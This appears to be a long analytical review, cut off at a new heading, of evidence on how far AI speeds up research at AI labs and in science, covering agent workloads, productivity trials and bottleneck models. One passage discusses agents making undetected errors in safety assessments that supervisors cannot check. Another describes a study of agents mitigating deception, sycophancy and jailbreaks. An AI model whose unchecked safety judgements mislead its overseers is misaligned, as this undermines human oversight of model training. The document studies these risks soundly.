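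The staff reports happen to fit this, although it sounds impossible. The gain they reported tripled in about half a year, from 4-fold in the spring to 12-fold in October. The two figures come from different polls of people who may well misjudge their own speed, so the match could easily be luck. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that acceleration could sustain itself without more people and chips. At METR's estimated pace, AECI rose by about 14 points in that half-year, so staff output rose by roughly 8% per point, below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration.

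#### Compute

Cotra's squaring step depends on σ being 1. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort, so the 2.5-fold gain in Cotra's first step would be impossible. Conversely, if AI labour did raise research effort 2.5-fold with the usual supply of chips, σ must be above about 0.57, and the acceleration is evidence against the strictest kind of compute bottleneck.

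Tadepalli's argument weakens this reply. If Anthropic expanded its experimental compute in step with AI labour, an uplift of only 2.5 was enough to raise research effort 2.5-fold, and nobody has learned much about σ. The case for a 10-fold uplift then rests mostly on the Slack polls. Future gains would also depend on how fast Anthropic could keep adding chips, which it can't do every few weeks.

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind this finding is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it assumes that Anthropic's compute will keep growing. Still, the finding is some evidence against sceptical forecasts by outsiders such as Greenblatt, who had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

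#### The narrowness of benchmarks

AECI covers tasks that a computer or an expert can grade. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complicated real-world work. A model could get twice as good at graded tasks each year without improving as fast at deciding which research is worth doing. In that case, the uplift would level off once AI had taken over the coding.

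The usual reply is that acceleration needs only the narrow ability to improve algorithms, and much of that work is easy to grade. Staff also told METR about early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training. These are decent reasons to expect AI research to keep speeding up for a while. Superintelligence within a year would also require the new abilities to carry over to work that nobody knows how to grade.

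## What AI does in research work at OpenAI and in controlled tests

Two OpenAI reports, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), give figures on how much of the company's research AI already does. Most of these figures measure activity, which is much easier to count than progress. Controlled tests, which compare people working with and without AI or compare AI directly with people, are smaller but easier to interpret.

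### Agent hours and spending

In mid-August 2026, *agents* (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that someone in OpenAI's research organisation worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

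Agent workdays measure running time rather than research output. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours of running time. Four agents could use those hours to produce five useful experiments, or could spend much of them retrying things that fail. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours also adds a full workday. The count can also understate what agents do, because an agent may write in ten minutes a program that would take a person all day. So nobody can convert the 3.1 into an uplift.

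Spending has grown faster than running time. The table gives the value of one researcher's daily use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the September figures are calculated from the growth rates in the same article.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
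| Median researcher | over $600 | about $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may come from more expensive models and from changes in how the agents work. Still, $2,400 a day is $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, but the expense is no longer minor next to a salary. In September, Cunningham and colleagues thought that running AI workers took up only a small share of research budgets, but that may not stay true for long.

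### Which tasks agents finish

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme from Epoch AI that starts with deciding what to work on and ends with communicating results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output.

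Agents have replaced human colleagues in at least one role, helping researchers whose experiments have broken. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for this. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours and now works on other improvements.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a task with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
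| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, an AI classifier judged how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome, and it updated the method for the November comparison. Many other tasks succeed with some human help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

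The success rate depends heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

A spread this wide makes the rise since March hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they delegated only these two kinds of work and the agents never improved, an increase in monitoring from none to 39% of delegated tasks would raise the average success rate from 25% to 46%. OpenAI did see monitoring grow, but it also saw researchers delegate more complex work, which should have lowered the average. Better models therefore probably explain a good part of the rise.

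Task length seems to matter less than one might expect. OpenAI measured a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks and 35% on six-hour tasks. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour, the rate on six-hour tasks would be 21%. The measured rate may be higher partly because researchers choose long tasks more carefully. Success rates differ by 54 percentage points between monitoring and serving code, compared with 11 between the two length groups.

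The 25% figure fits poorly with the view that AI does best where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expected some of the largest gains in making models run faster, where a computer can measure the speed of the serving code. One possible explanation is that such code also has to fit into a large system that other people maintain. The agents also had to finish without help, which is harder than improving a score over many attempts.

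### Code, experiments and ideas

In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*), Grendel1209 (2026) interprets OpenAI's November charts as showing that code per contributor has risen roughly eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled out. According to the September report, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot.

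From a similar rise at Anthropic, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred an uplift of more than 2, though others at METR disagree.

A shortage of chips would explain why experiments have grown so much less than code. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models in the same week. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips waiting, as they would if compute rather than labour were scarce.

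Grendel1209 takes the flat line as evidence against METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, since the two companies' models have similar capabilities and should help their researchers by similar amounts. The suspicion is reasonable, but a count of experiments is weak evidence for it. If chips limit how many experiments researchers can run, agents would help mainly by making each experiment more informative. Experiments may also have become larger.

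Epoch AI measured output from outside the company, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, people produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing fraction of the days they contributed. However, Codex is a product, and building it is closer to ordinary software engineering than to research.

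Code and experiments don't show where the ideas come from. In OpenAI's November interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

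OpenAI wrote in September that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as the individual measures. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps compute, to become the bottlenecks.

### What teams would give up for their agents

The November report also has a survey that allows a rough estimate of uplift. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute.

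A team that is indifferent between keeping its agents and keeping 40% of its staff must think that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without. That is an uplift of 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. The answer about compute makes it possible to estimate the effect on research effort as well. Suppose that:

research effort = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

If the two losses are equally bad, then 0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a), so a is 0.41. Compute's weight, 1 − a, is then 59%, close to the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill guessed for AI companies. Agents multiply research effort by 1.67^0.41, or 1.23.

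This calculation is crude because it assumes that σ between labour and compute is 1 and combines two medians that may come from different people. People may also refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's informal staff poll is striking. If agents made people 12 times as productive, a team should be willing to lose 92% of its staff to keep the agents.

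### METR's trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR paid them $150 an hour and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

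The slowdown is now history. Agents that can work through a whole task spread quickly during 2025, and METR began a new trial in August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
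| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to people citing the 18% as a measured productivity boost.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they reported were unreliable.

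One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. A few such tasks could change the result completely. Take nine ordinary tasks that each need 2 hours, on which AI saves 6%, and add one of those 20-hour tasks. Without AI the ten take 38 hours, and with it they take 19. The trial would record a 6% saving for someone who had become twice as fast. (The developer might never have done the 20-hour task by hand, in which case doubling overstates the value of the extra work.)

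TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in the tasks that developers did submit. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, and the tasks they held back would probably have had above-average gains. METR agrees that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the data suggest "material acceleration". That wording seems strong, because the intervals around the estimates include zero.

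A METR survey in May 2026 put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, but such self-reports may be too high. Developers in the 2025 trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI when they were really working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the survey's range to between 0.9 and 1.3 times. There is no particular reason to assume the error stayed the same, though, and it may well have shrunk as people gained experience.

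In November, METR tried a design in which everyone works with AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

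Because everyone does the same task, participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI. But the 1.8 figure is relative to working with Opus 4.6, so the uplift over working without AI could be considerably higher. The task, making a script run faster, also has an unusually clear score, so the speedup may not carry over to work such as choosing better experiments.

### Agents against 28 alignment researchers

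All of these trials measure how much AI helps people who are still doing the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could replace researchers. They gave AI agents at Anthropic ten problems in *alignment*, the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend. The problems included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get a model to break its rules).

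Each problem had public benchmarks. The agents devised training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several benchmarks at once, while largely preserving its general ability. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks.

The agents' best methods beat the researchers'. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents probably had not just found tricks for raising particular scores. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve their results.

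The contest favoured the agents in one respect. The people produced "one-shot" methods, while the agents could optimise against the scores, and Chen and colleagues compared the people with the agents' best methods. Picking the best of many attempts is a large advantage, even if the agents are no better than the people at producing a single method. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one.

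That is a fair test, since a company would use agents the same way. It also qualifies Tadepalli's point that no number of first-year students could match a great researcher. When a reliable score can be used to pick the best attempt, a large number of mostly mediocre attempts can yield an excellent one.

### Choosing between research proposals

Without a score, someone has to judge which idea is best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI does this by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

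With only 92 pairs, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing and clearly below 77%. In November, Wang repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but there is no sign that AI's general progress during those months improved this skill.

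The difference between 60% and 77% matters more when there are many proposals to choose from. If quality and the judge's opinion both follow bell curves, the correlation between them, c, follows from the judge's accuracy on pairs:

c = sin(π × (accuracy − ½))

That gives 0.75 for humans and 0.31 for the best model. Multiplying c by the advantage of the best proposal gives the average quality of the judge's choice, in standard deviations above a typical proposal:

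| Who chooses | From 10 proposals | From 100 | From 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect score | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| A human who is right on 77% of pairs | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| A model that is right on 60% of pairs | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, the model choosing from 1,000 proposals does worse than the human choosing from 10. Cheap AI labour can supply the extra 990 proposals, but it gains little from them. (The calculation treats the experts' labels as the truth, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed.)

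AI has a similar weakness when it writes proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same problems and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

A mismatch alone could mean that the models had found good ideas that people overlooked. To check this, experts rated proposals and published papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected chance of success. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the lowest ratings.

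### When nobody can check the result

Broader tests show the same divide. On 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of its strong performance on a task that involves training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

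Long tasks are a problem mainly when errors stay hidden until the end. An agent that gets a score every few minutes can abandon a bad approach early, so even a week-long project is effectively a series of short ones. When a project's value becomes clear only after months, the agent has no feedback to correct itself with in the meantime, and people supervising it have the same difficulty.

Checking takes effort even where errors are easy to recognise. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports.

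*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in alignment research such errors may go unnoticed. Some of the work involves answering vague questions, such as whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe, and people can't reliably grade the answers. Agents could therefore make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors spot, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The company would then rely on a convincing but wrong assessment when it went ahead with training its next model.

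## How far AI speeds up science outside AI companies

Most sciences have a dependable way to find out whether an idea is right, which alignment research often lacks. But that may mean an experiment that takes months, and faster AI doesn't make cells grow faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models how much such delays matter. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones who introduced the idea production function.) In the model, the gain in a field depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

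### The cost of a unit of research

Jones starts with a laboratory that has a fixed budget. People can do every task. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them, and the laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. In the symbols used so far, the rate of progress is:

dA/dt = δ × A^θ × budget / C

C = [share × m^(1−σ) + (1 − share) × p^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

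A is whatever the field is trying to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer. C is the cost of one unit of research, which is an average of the cost of a task when a machine does it, m, and when a person does it, p, weighted by the share of tasks that machines do. σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, as in Tadepalli's model. When σ is zero, C is an ordinary weighted average, and as σ rises, C gets closer to the cost of the cheaper tasks.

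Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task. Jones uses the model to estimate these returns. If machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1% times the capital share. Jones takes that share to be about a third, so the gain is about a third of a percent. As long as σ is below 1, further improvements add less and less, because once the machine tasks cost almost nothing, there is little left to save by making them cheaper.

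If AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks, the rate of progress rises by this factor:

ceiling = [h × (1 − capital share)]^(−1/(1−σ))

where h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. The exponent is the same as in Tadepalli's ceiling. The next table uses a capital share of a third. Most of the middle column comes from Jones, and the last column repeats the calculation for a slightly higher σ that the paper also considers.

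| What AI does infinitely well | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All existing machine tasks | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Those, plus 25% of human tasks | 4 | 8 |
| Those, plus 50% of human tasks | 9 | 27 |
| Those, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 | 3,400 |

The second row covers only work that machines already do, so it doesn't show the full effect of superintelligence. Most of what people hope for from AI belongs in the lower rows, where it takes over work from scientists. Jones therefore concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks.

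The capital share of a third is probably too high for the upper rows. Jones points out that it includes buildings and materials, which AI can't replace. If only the 6% that US universities spend on equipment and software counts, infinitely good machines would speed up research by 13%. These gains are also only initial, and part of the acceleration fades where θ is below 1.

#### A cancer drug and a set of computer science papers

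To develop a cancer drug, researchers find the mutation that drives the cancer, then work out the structure of the protein involved and how chemical changes affect it. They look for a compound that blocks the protein without serious side effects, then test the compound on cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein structures far faster than laboratories can measure them. Jones argues that this has not sped up drug design as a whole very much.

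Suppose finding protein structures used to account for 10% of the cost of developing a drug (an invented figure). If AlphaFold makes that step free and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, drug development goes 1.23 times as fast for the same money. That would be a large gain from one piece of software, but much smaller than the improvement in finding structures.

Jones would like to measure these quantities for each field, and gives PaperBench as an example of how. In this test, AI tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, which are divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system in the original 2025 study completed 21% of them. If people had done all the tasks before, and AI now did that 21% at no cost, replications could go at most 1.6 times as fast with a σ of 0.5. The 21% is out of date, but newer systems could take the same test.

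#### How strong the bottlenecks are

The σ of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the typical one. But the study looked at how output changes with the people involved, so its estimates reflect how well one colleague makes up for another. They may be weak evidence of how well abundant data analysis makes up for scarce experiments.

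Jones also argues, less formally, that inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics does not advance millions of times faster than it used to. This suggests that economics has other bottlenecks, but it doesn't show how much they slow the field. Hardly anyone spent much time inverting large matrices before computers, so speeding up that task would not have transformed economics.

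### Seven hours a week and a longer backlog

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

A scientist who does 47 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week has an uplift of about 1.18. But Codreanu says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, those scientists are left with at most about five hours.

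Self-reports like these may be too high, as they were in METR's 2025 trial with programmers. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

The answers about bottlenecks are more interesting because respondents didn't have to estimate their own speed. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for 25%. One would expect both changes if AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but no easier to test.

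A laboratory that can test only ten ideas a year can benefit from a longer backlog if it can tell which ideas are promising. But a longer backlog also means that a count of new hypotheses overstates how much faster a field is moving. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions, which no measure of hours saved would capture.

### Where the 2-fold and 16-fold estimates come from

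Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses records of AI use rather than recollection. Benjamin Jones is one of its three lead authors, and the study applies the same task-based thinking to 207,049 research sessions on Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The sessions come from personal subscriptions in August and September 2026. The researchers also surveyed 528 scientists.

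*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026) is a Korean summary of Anthropic's analysis of 200,000 scientific research sessions. One AI classifier identifies the research sessions, and another assigns each to a task in SciNet, a database that divides science into 34 fields and 7,262 tasks and lists estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each. Comparing the sessions with those hours shows where scientists use AI more or less than one would expect from the time the work takes.

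| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

The surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than the tasks they mostly gave to Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Use of Claude also varies by field. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounts for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions.

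The study bases its estimates of future progress on what scientists could do with AI rather than what they do with it now. It uses an AI model to rate how well AI could in theory perform each SciNet task, and an economic model to convert these ratings into research output. If scientists made full use of current AI, it could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Output would be 2.02 times today's in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science.

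Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If AI does 52% of the hours and the other 48% take as long as before, the same people can finish 1 / 0.48, or 2.1, times as many projects. At the median of 38%, they can finish 1.6 times as many, and at 27%, 1.4 times. In the full model, a higher σ raises the gain and equipment costs lower it, but output should still roughly double when AI can do half of the work.

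The larger figure, 15 to 16 times, assumes that AI does every step that isn't physical. By the same arithmetic, people would do about a sixteenth of today's work, or 6%. Because that share is so small, a slight change in it would change the estimate a lot. If the share were 10%, the gain would be 10-fold. If σ were 0.5, however, a share of 25% would be enough for a 16-fold gain.

Some coverage exaggerated the figures. 新智元 writes as if Claude had already doubled output in statistics, and its headline applies the 16-fold figure to research worldwide. Park says that these are scenarios built on assumptions, not forecasts, and that the highest figures are for statistics and computer science. In biology and chemistry, laboratory work keeps the gains smaller, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

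The inputs are also rough. AI helped to build SciNet, classified the sessions and rated its own abilities. In a test on 5,000 artificial sessions, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69% of the time. Such errors matter little for broad patterns, and the main correlations barely changed when the researchers kept only the sessions classified with high confidence. Inflated ability ratings would matter more. If AI could do only 40% of the hours of work in statistics, instead of about half, the gain would fall to 1.7-fold.

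SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63% of their time on things other than research, such as teaching and reviewing, which leaves about 15 hours of a 40-hour week for research. If the scientists in the Google survey are similar, and put all seven hours into research, their research time rises by nearly half. An overall uplift of 1.18 could therefore mean a much larger uplift in research itself.

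### When scientists follow up

A session log can't show whether AI replaced the scientist or only gave them a draft to correct. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) comes closer to showing this, with more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

Scientists asked for clarification, checking or a revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

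This measure is rather noisy. A follow-up may mean that the answer was wrong, or that it was interesting enough to pursue. A scientist who got a useless answer may have closed the window without following up. So the lack of a follow-up in the other two thirds of requests doesn't show that AI handled them alone.

The messages also show that scientists often ask AI what to investigate while they are still exploring. Once they are developing a particular research question, they usually bring the idea themselves and ask AI to refine or criticise it. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. But they had signed up for the plan, so they were likely to be optimistic, and faster tasks don't guarantee faster discovery.

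### More projects, but no more papers

Surveys and logs share the problem that scientists choose whether to use AI. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports on research in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, on a narrower range of topics. AI may have caused some of that difference, but energetic scientists with large teams are also the most likely to try new tools, and they would have published more anyway.

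Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial. In March 2026, its researchers recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Over the following six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but did not submit or post more papers than the control group did.

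The same study followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than the others, and an AI grader rated it more highly. The trial gives much less reason to credit the agents than this comparison seems to give on its own.

Six months is a short time in social science, where a project begun in April may not become a paper until the following year, so the missing papers could still appear. They may not if the extra projects are ones that people used to abandon at the idea stage for good reasons.

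The trial probably understates what agents can do for someone who uses them heavily, because the control group was also free to use AI, and many did. About 42% of the scientists with free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, and 39% used it to check whether results were robust, compared with 28%. The 14% is therefore the effect of offering people one tool for two months, during a year when coding agents were spreading anyway. Among the social scientists surveyed, regular use rose from 20% in March to 40% in October.

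### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Jones expects AI to speed up research most in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics. In that field, AI has moved in about a year from helping researchers to doing the central part of their job. The Decoder reported that when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that AI could solve only 1% to 2% of open problems with minimal human help.

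In October 2026, a Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every possibility takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had long ago found faster methods, but these only made the growth less steep. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n.

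The new algorithm, discovered by AI, has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. This refutes the hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for years to argue that many other problems were hard. OpenAI released its own AI refutation the same month, with a computer-checked proof, and people posted simpler versions within days (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

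Some successes depend on the amount of work AI can do. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of running time, or 440 working years, which is more than any mathematics department could put in over four days.

There is a dispute over how much of that solution came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Such disputes make it hard to say how completely AI has replaced researchers, but either way, AI can now produce proofs that few if any people could.

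In a similar case from theoretical physics, the former physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to extend a calculation of how particles scatter in a simplified theory. Physicists do such calculations in stages called loops, each more precise and much harder than the last. Von Hippel chose a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation it needed, since nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea is to find. Claude met the challenge in about a month, according to his guest post for Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026).

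Easy checking helps AI a great deal in mathematics, as it does in software, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is far less work than reading a long proof.

Choosing what to prove may be harder to hand over to AI than proving it. Mathematicians had identified 3-SAT and the Navier–Stokes equations as important long before AI worked on them, and a list of famous open problems is a kind of benchmark. If picking the problem and understanding the answer account for 10% of mathematicians' work, progress could be up to 100 times as fast under Jones's formula with a σ of 0.5, ignoring equipment. Mathematicians would still be the bottleneck, and many proved theorems would be waiting for them to understand.

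AI's breadth of knowledge might help with choosing research problems. *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a published talk, describes how scientists must specialise more as knowledge accumulates. Papers tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI with knowledge of every field should in principle face a smaller penalty.

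In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct, but Claude's broad knowledge was evidently not enough to identify the questions researchers cared about. They were often of little scientific interest until experts in each field steered the work towards such questions.

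### Laboratories

A biologist who wants to know what a protein does can ask AI for a prediction, but then has to make the protein and test it in a living system. SciNet attributes 28.6% of research time to gathering data. If AI did everything else instantly and data gathering took as long as ever, research would go only 3.5 times as fast. (Some data gathering is just downloading files, which AI does well. In a laboratory, much of it isn't.)

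Robots could in principle remove this limit. James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who builds automated research systems, tells Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be too expensive for most researchers. Models could simulate the experiments instead, but they need a lot of training data, most of which comes from experiments.

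How well AI works as a tool for analysis also varies by field. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 published comparisons between AI and older methods. AI was both better and cheaper to run in 38% of cases in Earth and space sciences and 8% in the life sciences, the lowest share of any group of fields.

Much of the difference comes from what AI replaces. Earth scientists often use enormous simulations, and AI reduced the computing needed for simulations about 600-fold on average where the saving could be calculated. Biologists mostly use ordinary statistics, which need very little computing, so AI typically gives them better predictions but uses more computing. That is reasonable for a laboratory whose main expense is experiments, so the 8% figure makes AI look less useful to biologists than it probably is. The comparisons end in early 2025 and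 leave out the newest systems.

The strongest reason to expect more from AI in laboratories is that it might reduce the number of experiments needed for each discovery. Researchers at AI companies make the same argument about compute. If one in a hundred of the compounds a laboratory tests works, and AI can raise that to one in ten, the laboratory gets ten times as many successes from the same equipment, even without robots.

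GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new materials, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of. Jones compares research to a corridor of closed doors, which GNoME labels. But someone still has to make each material, test whether it has the predicted properties and turn it into something useful.

### A paper that MIT disowned

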